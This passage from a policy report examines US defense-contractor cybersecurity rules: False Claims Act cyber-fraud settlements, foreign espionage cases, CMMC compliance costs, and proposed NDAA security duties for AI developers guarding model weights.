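When a company vouches for its own compliance, the main penalty for lying comes from the False Claims Act. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money is liable for up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A contractor that bills DoD under a contract with clause 7012, knowing it hasn't met the requirements, may be making a false claim with every invoice.

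The law also rewards informants. An employee who knows that the company's score is false can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, usually between 15 and 30 percent. In 2021 the Justice Department began a Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative to apply the law to cybersecurity. Since 2022 DoD's inspector general has supported five of its investigations. Four settlements show the range:

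| Contractor | Settlement | Amount | What the government or a whistleblower alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022 | $9 million | The rocket engine maker misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | The company posted a score of 104 and left it there for almost a year after its own consultant calculated -142 |
| Raytheon, RTX and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Raytheon used a system without the required protections for work on 29 contracts and subcontracts |
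| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | The company failed to put required protections in place on two Navy contracts |

Whistleblowers started the first three cases. The one who sued Aerojet Rocketdyne was its former senior director of cybersecurity. LOGZONE's case came from the government's own assessment, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*, which names no whistleblower. The suspension affects neither of these two main ways such a case begins. Jenner & Block suggests that the risk of liability may even have grown, because DoD now relies more heavily on companies' statements about themselves.

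The settlements hurt small companies much more than large ones. LOGZONE paid about three-quarters of the little over $682,000 it had received under the two contracts. Half of the payment was restitution, and the company didn't admit liability. For RTX, which has tens of billions of dollars in annual sales, $8.4 million is a minor expense.

Cases are also rare. Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026) notes that LOGZONE was the first cybersecurity settlement to become public that fiscal year, almost nine months in, though Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) places it in a "growing line" of such settlements. Health care accounted for over $5.7 billion of the more than $6.8 billion the government recovered under the False Claims Act in fiscal year 2025. With tens of thousands of companies holding CUI, a contractor with a false score faces little risk of a lawsuit unless an employee reports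 it.

The law also punishes contractors for misreporting their security, whereas what matters most to national security is whether foreign spies get the designs. The valve maker makes a false claim if it posts a false score of 110, even if nobody attacks it, but not if it posts an honest 40 and a foreign intelligence service takes its drawings. Damages depend mainly on what the government paid the company, so on a $200,000 valve contract they bear little relation to what the drawings are worth to a foreign navy. The law therefore gives the valve maker a good reason to report its score truthfully, but a much weaker one to spend more on protecting the drawings.

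## Have the rules kept foreign services out?

Foreign intelligence services have stolen information from US defense contractors before and since the current rules took effect. Court papers, official advisories and news reports show what the thieves took in some cases. It is usually harder to learn whether the company had neglected a required safeguard or the thieves had got past all of them.

### An engineer at a naval contractor

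Chi Mak was an engineer at Power Paragon, a naval contractor in California. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Agent Sentenced to Over 24 Years in Prison* (2008), contacts in China sent him lists of the information they wanted, including Navy research on nuclear-powered submarines. They told him to attend seminars and put what he learned on computer disks. Mak's wife helped him copy the material and his nephew encrypted it. In October 2005, investigators found a disk hidden in luggage as his brother and sister-in-law tried to board a flight from Los Angeles to China.

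A jury convicted Mak in 2007 of conspiracy, attempted export violations, failing to register as a foreign agent and lying to investigators. Prosecutors didn't charge him with espionage because the government hadn't classified the material. The news agency Trend reports that the material concerned a quiet electric drive for submarines and was marked as off limits to foreigners.

Mak's job gave him a legitimate reason to handle technical information, so better protection against hackers would have made little difference. His case raises more doubts about the government's vetting. The judge said Mak had lied on security clearance forms, according to 6abc's *Engineer gets 24.5 years in prison*, and the government investigates applicants for clearances. The public accounts don't mention any required step that Power Paragon missed. A watchful manager might have asked why Mak was collecting so much,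 but many honest engineers go to technical seminars.

The judge wrote that "we will never know the full extent of the damage". Investigators had seized one disk, but they couldn't tell from it what else might already have reached China.

### The theft of aircraft data

Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation trade, helped hackers steal from US defense contractors from October 2008 to March 2014, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*. He emailed his partners, whom the department describes as Chinese military officers, advice on which people, companies and technologies to target. One of them would break into a company's computers and send Su lists of the files there. Su chose which files to take and translated some of them into Chinese. The group then wrote reports to a department of the Chinese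 military's General Staff on the value of what it had stolen.

The victims included Boeing, and the stolen data concerned the C-17 military transport plane and certain fighter jets. The hackers claimed to have taken about 630,000 files (65 gigabytes) on the C-17 alone, according to The Register (2016). Su also hoped to sell some of the data for his own profit. Canadian police arrested him in 2014, and a US judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison in 2016.

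Export law already made it illegal to send this data to China, but it didn't give Boeing a list of computer safeguards to follow. GAO dates the federal government's first security control requirements for contractors' unclassified information to 2016, although DoD had been working with selected companies on the problem since 2007. The case is therefore useful mainly as an example of what a foreign service could do, even to one of the largest contractors, before the rules existed.

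### Undersea warfare data on an unclassified network

The 110 requirements were in force in June 2018, when the Washington Post reported that Chinese government hackers had broken into a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, a submarine research organization. The hackers took 614 gigabytes of data, including material on submarine communications, according to Fortune's *Chinese Hackers Steal Sensitive Data on U.S. Subs and Missiles* (2018). They also got information on Sea Dragon, a secretive project that Defense News' *Chinese hackers steal sensitive Navy program data* (2018) describes as an effort to develop a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines.

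The contractor had kept this material on an unclassified network. Officials told the Post that the files would count as classified if combined, according to *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*, HeraldNet's reprint of the story. The 110 requirements are the same whether a company holds ten sensitive drawings or a hundred thousand. The broader duty of adequate security should rise with the harm a loss would do, but to meet it, a company has to recognize when its collection has become more sensitive than any single file in it. A contractor may not be able to judge that without knowing what the Navy considers secret.

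If officials had classified the collection, it would have belonged on a system the government had approved for classified work. The accounts don't explain why the collection wasn't classified, so the Navy may share the blame with its contractor. They also don't name the company or describe how the hackers got in, so an outsider can't tell whether the company had met the 110 requirements. A Navy spokesman confirmed that companies must notify the government of cyber incidents, but that duty doesn't prevent a theft.

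### Two advisories from 2022

In 2022, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US networks, published two advisories with the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA). The first, *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Target Cleared Defense Contractor Networks*, covers a campaign that ran from at least January 2020 to February 2022. The victims were large and small companies with security clearances that worked for the Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force and on intelligence programs. In some cases the intruders kept their access for at least six months and regularly took emails and files.

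The stolen information was unclassified, but it showed how quickly the United States was developing and deploying weapons, what its vehicles could do and how it planned to build its communications networks. At one company in 2021, the intruders took hundreds of documents on its products, its dealings with other countries, and internal personnel and legal matters. The agencies warned that a foreign service could use stolen emails to choose people to recruit, so hacking an office network can also help it find insiders like Chi Mak.

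The Russian hackers mostly used common methods. They guessed simple passwords, tricked employees with emails and exploited known flaws in software that companies hadn't updated. The 110 requirements address all three through limits on password guesses, a second proof of identity, staff training and timely software fixes. Some victims had therefore probably neglected a required safeguard, although CISA doesn't say how any of them scored.

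Even full compliance might not have kept the Russians out. CISA reports that they looked for new ways in as companies repaired known flaws. When some victims reset the passwords of accounts they knew were compromised, the intruders switched to other accounts. The requirements would have made the campaign slower and more expensive, but a service that badly wanted one company's files could have spent the extra time and money.

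The second advisory, CISA's *Impacket and Exfiltration Tool Used to Steal Sensitive Information*, concerns one unnamed defense company. Several advanced persistent threat groups had probably broken into its network, though CISA doesn't attribute them to any country. Some got into its email server by mid-January 2021, and investigators couldn't determine how. Attackers searched mailboxes within hours and took contract files from shared drives in February. From late July to mid-October, they removed the remaining sensitive files with a custom tool that could copy files at set times to blend in with normal traffic.

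CISA began responding in November 2021, about ten months after the first known access, and some of the attackers kept their access until January 2022. Clause 7012's 72-hour reporting deadline does not shorten such a delay, because it runs from discovery.

The attackers used a former employee's account, among others. The 110 requirements include protecting systems when people leave, so if the company held information the clause covers, it had probably missed at least one. Closing the account might not have saved the files, because the attackers also controlled an administrator's account and, in March 2021, exploited flaws in the email server software that had just become public.

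### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the thieves took | Main rules at the time | Was a required safeguard missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi Mak, arrested 2005 | Restricted data on warship technology | Export law; the industrial security program for clearances | None identified at the company; Mak had access through his job |
| Su Bin, 2008–2014 | Data on the C-17 and fighter jets | Export law | No list of computer safeguards existed for most of the period |
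| Navy contractor, reported 2018 | 614 gigabytes on undersea warfare | Clause 7012 and the 110 requirements | Unknown |
| Russian campaign, 2020–2022 | Emails and files on weapons, vehicles and communications | Clause 7012; the industrial security program for classified work | Probably, at some of the victims |
| Unnamed company, 2021–2022 | Contract files and other sensitive documents | Clause 7012, if the company held covered information | Probably; the first way in is unknown |

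No company in these cases is known to have met every requirement and still lost its secrets. Investigators also didn't show in any of them that a missing safeguard alone let the thieves in. The cases therefore can't settle whether the requirements are too weak or companies ignore them. The audits that found contractors without basic protections suggest that neglect is at least partly to blame.

In the public accounts of all five cases, the information was sensitive but not formally classified. This could mean that the industrial security program works. Companies keep classified files on approved systems that are much harder to reach from the internet, and a foreign service may find it easier to work out a weapon's design from unclassified drawings. It could also mean that the government keeps thefts of classified files secret, and there is some evidence for this. *Cybersecurity Readiness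 Review* (Bayer, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Secretary of the Navy ordered an independent review in October 2018 after "several significant compromises of classified and sensitive information". The public knows about few of these compromises.

Mak and Su went to prison, but the Department of Justice's announcements of their prosecutions mentioned no penalty for Mak's employer or the companies hacked in Su's case. CISA did not name the victims in either of its advisories. Anonymity encourages companies to ask for help, but it also prevents customers and researchers from comparing a victim's security with what its contracts required.

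### What the government counts

The government also collects figures on attempts to steal secrets. Cleared companies must report suspicious contacts to DCSA, which receives about 30,000 reports a year. Its staff narrow these to 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports of enemy activity, according to a DCSA official in Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries*. The 30,000 reports average between two and three a year for each of the roughly 12,500 cleared facilities, although large weapons companies surely report far more than five-person consultancies.

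Recent official statements give no sign that the threat has eased. In April 2026 GAO reported that foreign entities try to obtain classified information and technology from industry thousands of times a year. In January, DCSA (2026) described a shift from purely technical attacks toward approaches to people. Résumés sent to cleared companies made up 28 percent of reported attempts. Another 21 percent involved experts, for example through offers of paid consulting, and 16 percent exploited business dealings such as partnerships. DCSA attributed 43 percent of the attempts to entities from East Asia and the Pacific. Aircraft systems and software were among the most sought-after technologies.

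DCSA's figures leave out much of the industry, because most defense contractors have no clearance and clause 7012 doesn't require them to report approaches to employees. The figures may also exaggerate the shift toward approaches to people, because a personnel office can easily notice and report an unexpected résumé from abroad, while a careful hacker may go unnoticed for a year. The number of attempts is also a poor guide to losses, since DCSA's percentages don't show how many attempts succeeded, and one good forgery could do more harm than a thousand clumsy applications. The rise in suspicious-contact reports that GAO noted in 2018 could have come from more spies, more alert employees or both.

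The figures for hacking are even weaker. Contractors reported 248 cyber incidents to DoD between March 2015 and June 2018, or about 75 a year. Across the roughly 82,000 companies that DoD later expected to need CMMC's levels for controlled unclassified information (CUI), that is one report per company about every 1,100 years. A reportable incident includes any compromise of a system with covered information, so the definition doesn't explain the low number. Many companies must have missed intrusions or failed to report them.

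Bayer and colleagues reached the same conclusion from inside the Navy. After 85 interviews and 31 site visits, they found that the Navy and DoD knew of only a very small subset of incidents and had fully investigated fewer still. Officials often couldn't easily share what they did learn because it was so highly classified. The reviewers judged that relying on suppliers to report their own weaknesses and breaches had "demonstrably failed". They didn't investigate individual thefts, so this is a judgment by people with good access rather than a measurement.

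They also disagreed with the idea that contractors need to be pushed. They argued that companies are as motivated as military personnel to protect their own inventions, but that the Navy hadn't warned them adequately about the threat. Earlier and more frequent warnings would let companies devise their own defenses. This argument is persuasive for a company that owns the design it might lose, but less so for the valve maker, whose drawings may belong to the Navy and would hurt the Navy most if they reached a foreign fleet.

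### Why the record can't show the rules' effect

No published study appears to measure whether clause 7012, CMMC or the industrial security program reduces thefts by foreign services. Mitch and colleagues lacked the public data to compare how much security different regimes produce, but they identified features associated with better compliance, such as enough inspectors and real penalties. Compliance is easier to observe than security, but a company can comply without being secure. In the payment card industry, for example, some scanning tools used to check companies missed known weaknesses, so companies received certificates despite serious gaps.

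Counting known thefts before and after a rule doesn't solve the problem, because the number depends on three things that change at once:

known thefts = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone discovers

A good rule should lower the share that succeed. But it should also raise the share that companies discover, since it requires them to keep records and look for intruders. Meanwhile foreign services may try more often. An example with invented numbers shows what can happen:

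| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that succeed | 10% | 6% |
| Actual thefts | 100 | 90 |
| Share discovered | 10% | 30% |
| Known thefts | 10 | 27 |

In this example, the rule cuts an attacker's chance of success by two-fifths, yet known thefts almost triple, so a newspaper reader would wrongly think the rule had failed. Readers could make the opposite mistake if attackers became better at hiding, because known thefts could fall while foreign services took more than ever.

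Comparing companies would help, but DoD's contractors have no natural comparison group. Contractors without CUI and commercial firms don't have to meet the 110 requirements, and they also have less that a foreign service wants. The government's own networks hold similar secrets, but Bayer and colleagues found that foreign rivals had also penetrated the Navy's systems and stolen massive amounts of information. Taking contractors' losses as proof that their rules failed would therefore cast the same doubt on the Navy's own security.

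Companies with and without a CMMC certificate would make a better comparison. However, those that sought a certificate early may already have had stronger security, so a study would have to match them with similar companies or assign assessments by lottery. It would also need a large sample, because serious thefts are probably rare in any one year. If 2 percent of uncertified companies lost sensitive files to a foreign service each year and certification cut this to 1 percent, a one-year study would need about 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, at a 5 percent false-positive rate. Only 1,074 companies had a certificate at the end of March 2026.

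Even a large study comparing certified and uncertified companies would fail if it relied on them to report thefts from their own networks, because certified companies might detect more intrusions and so appear less secure. Investigators would have to search the networks of both groups in the same way. DoD could start on a smaller scale by having the same team try to break into a random sample of certified and uncertified companies, which would test resistance directly without depending on anyone noticing a real spy. DoD developed measures of CMMC's results at GAO's urging, but it suspended the outside assessments before they became routine.

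### What the evidence supports

The rules have clearly not kept foreign services out. It is less clear whether they have reduced losses, but the best evidence that they could is how the attackers behaved. Between 2020 and 2022, Russian hackers were still getting into cleared companies by guessing passwords and exploiting old software flaws. A state has little reason to use its most advanced tools on a company with such weaknesses. If contractors had fixed these weaknesses, the hackers would have had to spend more time or money on each company and might have reached fewer.

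Foreign services kept out of company networks would have put some of their effort into other methods. The computer security requirements do much less against an employee who copies files for a foreign government or a consultant who is paid to talk. DCSA's figures show that foreign services already use hiring and consulting to reach cleared companies, and better computer security could lead more of them to do so. But recruiting an employee is slower and riskier for them than stealing a password, and Su Bin's partners could hardly have carried 630,000 files out of Boeing by hand.

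## What compliance costs and who pays

A defense contractor has to buy and run safeguards, spend money proving that it has them, and wait for assessors or officials to approve it. People arguing about CMMC often confuse these burdens. According to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, some critics confuse the price of an outside assessment with the larger cost of meeting the standards behind it.

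### DoD's estimates for CMMC

In its 2024 rule, the Department of Defense estimated what one company would pay at each CMMC level. Because companies had complained that its first estimates were too low, it included more preparation time and the use of consultants. "Larger" in the table means any company that isn't a small business.

| Cost for one company | Small | Larger |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment, each year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
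| Level 2 self-assessment, over three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2 outside assessment, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3 government assessment, over three years | $12,802 | $44,445 |
| Level 3 safeguards, once | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Level 3 safeguards, each year | $490,000 | $4.12 million |

Below Level 3, DoD's cost estimates for a larger company range from $4,042 for one year's self-assessment to $117,768 for a three-year certificate. The Level 1 estimate is higher for a small firm because DoD assumed that it would hire an outside technician at $260 an hour, while a larger company would use its own at about $97 an hour.

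A small firm's first Level 2 certificate costs about $102,000. The assessors get about $31,000 of that, a smaller share than the public debate suggests, so halving their fee would cut the total by only about 15 percent. The firm's outside IT provider gets about $46,000 for preparing the evidence and taking part in the assessment, and most of the rest is the cost of 126 hours of a director's time.

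DoD counted the cost of the safeguards themselves only at Level 3, where they far exceed all other costs. A small company would spend about $4.3 million in its first three years, less than 3 percent of it on Level 2 and Level 3 assessments. A larger one would spend about $33.6 million, about half a percent of it on assessments. At DoD's prices, the 1,487 companies it expected at this level, most of them small, would together spend roughly $7 billion to install the extra safeguards and $1.3 billion a year to maintain them.

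### The safeguards DoD left out

DoD's estimates for Levels 1 and 2 cover only the cost of proving compliance. They exclude the cost of the safeguards because, according to DoD, earlier rules already required them, so contractors should have paid for them by the end of 2017.

This accounting is sound for a rule that added no new safeguards at those levels, but many companies had never paid for the safeguards already required. CSIS notes that DoD's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all of them in violation. Such a company may need to buy new login tools, encryption or a separate network for its sensitive files, then pay each year for licenses, monitoring and staff.

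In a news release on the day of the July suspension, the Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that supports small companies, estimated that total compliance costs for a small firm "can reach" about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment (SBA 2026). A typical firm may pay less.

| Small firm at Level 2 | DoD: first assessment only | SBA: total compliance | Difference |
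|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | $34,277 | $388,600 | $354,323 |
| Outside assessment | $101,752 | $593,800 | $492,048 |

Firms that assess themselves and firms that face an outside assessor must meet the same 110 requirements. If safeguards explained the whole gap between the SBA and DoD cost estimates, the gap would be about the same for both groups, but it is almost $138,000 larger for firms that face an outside assessor. SBA's release doesn't break down its totals. SBA may put the cost of outside assessments higher than DoD does. It may also expect companies to buy more security when an outsider is going to look, in which case some of the extra money pays for protection that a self-assessing firm ought to have but doesn't.

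DFARS clause 7012 still requires the 110 safeguards during the suspension, so a small firm that already has them saves the difference between an outside assessment and a self-assessment, or about $67,000 over three years. A firm can save several hundred thousand dollars only by going without safeguards that its contracts require.

### Where the $7 billion came from

The largest figure in the debate is a cost of more than $7 billion a year. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*, DoD chief information officer Kirsten Davies told reporters on the day of the suspension that SBA's findings suggested small and medium-sized businesses could pay this much to gain approval in the program's later phases.

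SBA's own release gives no yearly total, but it states that the second phase would have required more than 120,000 small businesses to seek compliance. If each paid SBA's highest estimate, the total would be about $71 billion, or $7.1 billion a year over ten years. The figure may have been calculated this way, although neither the release nor the press report describes the method. If so, it applies the maximum cost to every firm, including those that could assess themselves and those that already had the safeguards.

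DoD's 2024 figures give a much smaller total, between $2.7 billion and $3 billion a year once the program is fully running. DoD expected about 76,600 companies to need a private assessor's certificate, at $105,000 to $118,000 each over three years. Some of the gap between that total and $7 billion comes from the cost of safeguards, and more of it comes from the number of companies. SBA's count of small businesses alone is far above the 80,598 companies of all sizes that DoD expected at Level 2.

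Some of those extra firms may have to meet Level 2. CSIS reports that prime contractors and some government buyers have been demanding it from small suppliers that have no access to controlled unclassified information (CUI), in case they need it later.

The rule gives little evidence of benefits to weigh against these costs. Its benefits section doesn't estimate how many thefts CMMC would prevent. It cites a 2010 estimate by the head of US Cyber Command that thieves took $300 billion of American intellectual property over computer networks each year. Preventing 1 percent of those losses would cover the yearly cost of the certificates, but the estimate is 16 years old and is for the whole economy, of which defense drawings are a small part.

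### Would small firms leave?

When DoD announced the suspension, it said that recent data, including SBA reports, "confirmed" that compliance was forcing innovative companies out of defense work. SBA's release says only that the pressures caused many firms "to leave or consider leaving", and gives no number for either group. SBA's Office of Advocacy was still collecting basic figures in March 2026, when it held a meeting to ask small firms what certification had cost them, according to its *Department of War Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2026).

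Washington Technology's *The real reason CMMC costs are shocking companies* (2026), an opinion article, gives a more precise forecast. It says unnamed industry analysts expect 15 to 20 percent of the industrial base, or 33,000 to 44,000 companies, to leave because compliance will cost more than their defense work is worth. That implies a base of 220,000 companies. More than 139,000 of them need only Level 1, and proving compliance at that level costs a small firm about $6,000 a year. If only the roughly 82,000 companies with more sensitive information left, 40 to 54 percent of them would have to go, which is hard to believe without a survey to support it.

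Reporting on particular companies suggests a smaller problem. Three aerospace companies told Reuters that they each had a handful of suppliers that would not comply with the stricter requirements, such as the audit (Lampert and Stone). The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, told Reuters that some firms with commercial customers were reconsidering defense work because of accumulating rules, of which CMMC is only one. Losing even one supplier can still do serious damage if it is the only maker of a part.

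A valve maker that leaves defense work because it can't afford to protect its drawings also takes a weak point out of the supply chain. But the Navy needs both valves and secrecy, so neither losing the firm nor keeping it with its drawings unprotected is a good result. In its announcement, DoD counts the departures as a loss but doesn't say which of the departing firms were secure.

### Waiting as a cost

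A company can also lose money while it waits for an assessment. DoD requires companies to have their CMMC status when a contract is awarded, so a company that starts late has only a few months to find an assessor and pass. DoD considered letting companies obtain the status after award, but decided that a winner that then failed would delay the whole project. It also rejected requiring the status at the time of the bid, because companies might not have enough time to obtain it after seeing the requirements.

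Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, judged that the ratio of companies to assessors did more than any cost figure to end the program. But the companies didn't all need certificates at once, because the requirement would have spread as DoD wrote new contracts. DoD's cost model assumed about 2,600 outside assessments in the second year of the rollout, or about 25 for each of the 103 authorized assessment firms. The queue would have become much worse in later years, or sooner if main contractors had kept asking for certificates before the government did.

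Government assessors usually start planning a Level 3 visit three to six months ahead, and the company must already hold a Level 2 certificate.

Delays in classified work can cost a company more than any fee. Because a company can't keep a reserve of cleared people, a firm that wins a classified contract may have to hire engineers and find them other work until their clearances arrive. If ten engineers who each cost $200,000 a year went six months without useful work, the firm would lose $1 million. A company with a foreign owner also has to wait for officials to approve a remedy for the owner's potential influence.

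### Who ends up paying

The government bears little of the direct cost of checking companies under CMMC. DoD estimated that its database for assessment results would cost about $4.6 million to build and $2.1 million a year to run, and it also pays for its own staff and the Level 3 assessments. The companies pay the private assessors. Cleared companies also pay for their own security staff, safes and alarms.

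Whether a company gets its money back depends on the type of contract. CSIS describes the main routes:

- **Cost-reimbursement contracts.** The government pays the contractor's allowable costs, which can include cybersecurity. The contractor must document them, and the contract must permit them.
- **Overhead.** A company can spread the cost of shared systems and staff across its projects. If the radar maker spends $1 million on a network that all its projects use, and 60 percent of its work is on cost-reimbursement contracts, the government might pay about $600,000.
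- **Fixed-price contracts.** The price doesn't change after the award, so the company has to build the expected cost into its bid. If it guesses too low, it absorbs the rest.

Companies asked DoD to state in the rule that they could recover the cost of repeat assessments, and DoD declined. A small parts supplier usually sells at a fixed price, so it runs a greater risk of absorbing that cost than a large contractor that develops new weapons at the government's expense.

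Companies that work only as subcontractors can't bill DoD, so they have to persuade a larger customer to accept a higher price. DoD awarded contracts containing clause 7012 to about 31,000 companies a year between 2019 and 2021, but it expected some 82,000 to need Level 2 or Level 3. Well over half of the companies with CUI must therefore work only for other contractors.

Suppose the valve maker does $200,000 of defense work a year. A Level 2 certificate costs it about $35,000 a year, so it would have to raise its prices by about 17 percent to cover it. A rival with $2 million of defense work could cover the same cost with an increase of less than 2 percent, and would probably win the next contract. A firm bidding for its first defense contract has an even harder time, because it must pay for the systems and the assessment before it earns anything from defense work.

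CSIS suggests covering one-time costs with ten-year SBA loans, which DoD could help repay through contract prices or forgive if the company meets its targets. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already run programs whose grants can cover CMMC compliance. Such aid seems a better way to help small firms than dropping the outside check, since most of the benefit of keeping a submarine's valve drawings secret goes to the country and very little to the valve maker.

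### A supplier's bill and an AI developer's

The same compliance bill takes a much larger share of revenue from a small manufacturer than from a frontier AI developer. Suppose, in round numbers, that a supplier with 50 employees sells $10 million of parts a year and a developer takes in $10 billion.

| Cost | Share of the supplier's revenue | Share of the developer's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 certificate, per year ($34,890) | 0.35% | 0.00035% |
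| SBA's highest estimate for a small firm ($593,800) | 5.9% | 0.006% |
| Level 3 safeguards in the first year, small company ($3.2 million) | 32% | 0.03% |
| Level 3 safeguards in the first year, larger company ($25.2 million) | 252% | 0.25% |

The supplier could pay for the certificate, would struggle to pay the amount SBA estimates, and could not fund Level 3 from its own earnings. All of these costs would be very small relative to the developer's revenue. Even if that revenue were only $1 billion a year, the most expensive item would take just 2.5 percent of it.

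The main complaint against CMMC, that its fixed costs are too high for small firms, therefore hardly applies to the few companies that train the most capable models. It would apply if a rule also covered their suppliers or small startups. Even a developer with high revenue may have little spare cash, since it may spend more on chips than it earns. An AI developer that sells to the public has no cost-reimbursement contract, so its investors and customers would pay for its security.

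### What stronger protection would cost an AI developer

The cost of Level 3 is a useful guide to the first step up, because Level 3 requires things a developer facing state hackers would also need, such as a round-the-clock security team. It is probably too low a guide for the top of RAND's scale. DoD's estimate covers safeguards for a company's office and engineering networks, while a developer at SL4 or SL5 would have to protect large clusters of chips that researchers use all day. The developer would also have to pay for shielded rooms and closer control over equipment suppliers. Some SL5 measures still had to be developed when RAND described them in 2024, which makes their cost hard to estimate. If the safeguards cost 100 times DoD's figure for a larger company at Level 3, the developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay $2.1 billion to install them, a serious expense that it could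 spread over several years.

Slower research could cost more than certification. A researcher who needs permission to open a file, or who can't connect a laptop to the training cluster, gets less done. If a developer spends $5 billion a year on research and security restrictions waste 5 percent of it, the loss is $250 million a year, more than 6,000 times the yearly cost of a Level 2 certificate for a larger company.

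Falling behind also costs money. If the computing power a model needs keeps halving every eight months as methods improve, a developer whose methods are one month out of date needs about 9 percent more computing power to match its rivals (2^(1/8) is about 1.09). On a training run that costs $1 billion, the delay would add about $90 million.

Limits on foreign staff could be the most damaging restriction. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, 300 of them foreign citizens, and applies the industrial security program's limits on foreign citizens to its most important research. If it needed six months to replace each of the 300, it would lose 150 researcher-years, or 15 percent of a year's work. Some of the researchers who left would also join competitors, possibly abroad.

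Someone could therefore accept every figure in the CMMC debate and still oppose defense-style rules for AI. On this view, assessment fees are trivial for a frontier developer, and the main harm is slower research by fewer talented people. A country could lose its lead in AI that way even if nothing were stolen. The people harmed would also find this hard to prove, because nobody can identify a discovery that a restriction prevented.

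The best reply is that a developer can put the heaviest restrictions where they are least burdensome. Few employees need to copy a complete set of model weights, so tight control over copying would leave most researchers' work unchanged. Vetting also need not exclude every foreign citizen. These measures cost much less than moving the whole company into a sealed building. The reply is weaker for research ideas, which people have to share to improve.

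Theft also slows a developer down relative to its rivals, so the cost of restrictions needs to be weighed against the losses they prevent. If a stolen model would do $5 billion of harm to the developer and the public, restrictions that cost $250 million a year would be worthwhile if they cut the yearly chance of a theft by more than five percentage points. Restrictions on copying weights might well achieve that against an intelligence service's routine operations. Against a state's top-priority effort, the same spending might reduce the risk much less, and a developer that had also slowed its research to get that reduction would have lost time as well as money.

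## Defense-style duties already placed on AI developers

Congress has already told DoD to write security rules that require the AI companies it buys from to protect model weights, among other things. The White House has offered AI developers help against foreign theft, and the Commerce Department has ordered one developer to keep foreign nationals away from two of its models. Of the three measures, only the Commerce Department's order could bind a developer that doesn't want government business.

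### Section 1513

Congress passes a defense authorization act every year to set policy for DoD. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Its section 1513 orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that DoD acquires, and then to make contractors follow it. The text, in the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers each AI system that DoD acquires, along with the parts that went into building and running it:

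- the source code
- the model's numerical parameters, including its weights
- details of the methods and algorithms behind it
- the data that developers used to build it
- the software that tests whether it is trustworthy

Section 1513 goes well beyond clause 7012, which doesn't cover a commercial model's weights because they aren't CUI. It treats the developer's property, including its research methods, as something to protect once DoD buys a system built from it.

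The section covers only systems that DoD has acquired, which leaves a large gap. If a developer sells DoD this year's model while training next year's, the section doesn't cover next year's model, which a foreign intelligence service would probably rather have. DoD will also have to decide whether paying to use a model on the developer's servers counts as acquiring it.

The framework must address theft, accidental exposure, tampering, poisoned training data and counterfeit parts. It must also address insider threats, but that passage concerns DoD's own workforce. A foreign service's recruitment of a researcher at the developer would fall under the general heading of theft.

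Section 1513 directs DoD to give priority to the most capable AI systems, those "of highest interest to cyber threat actors", and to identify them from risk assessments and threat reports. Contractors with such systems would face requirements designed with those attackers in mind, though the section doesn't mention foreign states. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers the government uses for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information. A developer could therefore have to guard unclassified weights almost as if they were secret, a much higher standard than the 110 requirements that protect the radar maker's drawings.

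Another part of the same act does name states as a threat. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* directs the NSA to identify which parts of AI development would help "nation-state adversaries" if they gained access, and how to detect and recover from their attacks. The result is guidance, so companies are not required to follow it.

### How section 1513 depends on CMMC

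Congress requires the framework, as far as feasible, to draw on NIST's security publications and extend existing DoD programs, including CMMC. The Secretary must then amend DFARS, or take similar action, so that the requirements bind any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under an agreement with DoD. This includes cloud companies.

If DoD follows this plan, AI developers will inherit CMMC's problems along with its structure. While CMMC's outside assessments remain suspended, a framework built on it could impose strict requirements but leave companies to assess their own compliance.

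Section 1513 addresses the concern that security slows research by requiring DoD to weigh any delay to AI development against the reduction in risk. DoD must also keep the requirements narrow and adjust them to each company's task, so a firm that only stores a model does not have to follow rules written for the laboratory that trained it.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. It only required a progress update to Congress by June 16, 2026, 180 days after the act became law. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (January 2026) described how the framework would enter DFARS and CMMC "once developed", so it did not exist then. Until DoD puts the requirements into its purchasing rules or contracts, the section places a duty on DoD but not on any company.

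The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave DoD 180 days to adopt a security policy for the AI it uses, and until August 31, 2026 to report on threats and protections. That policy covers DoD's systems but not the developers' laboratories.

Once section 1513 takes effect, it will require DoD's AI contractors to adopt safeguards designed with strong attackers in mind, as CMMC's Level 3 was. Nothing in the section prevents DoD from testing whether skilled teams can steal the model weights, and DoD could use such tests to make contractors responsible for withstanding attackers of a given skill. The section's framework must also cover incident reporting, so it could create a duty to report incidents too.

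### Developers with government contracts and clearances

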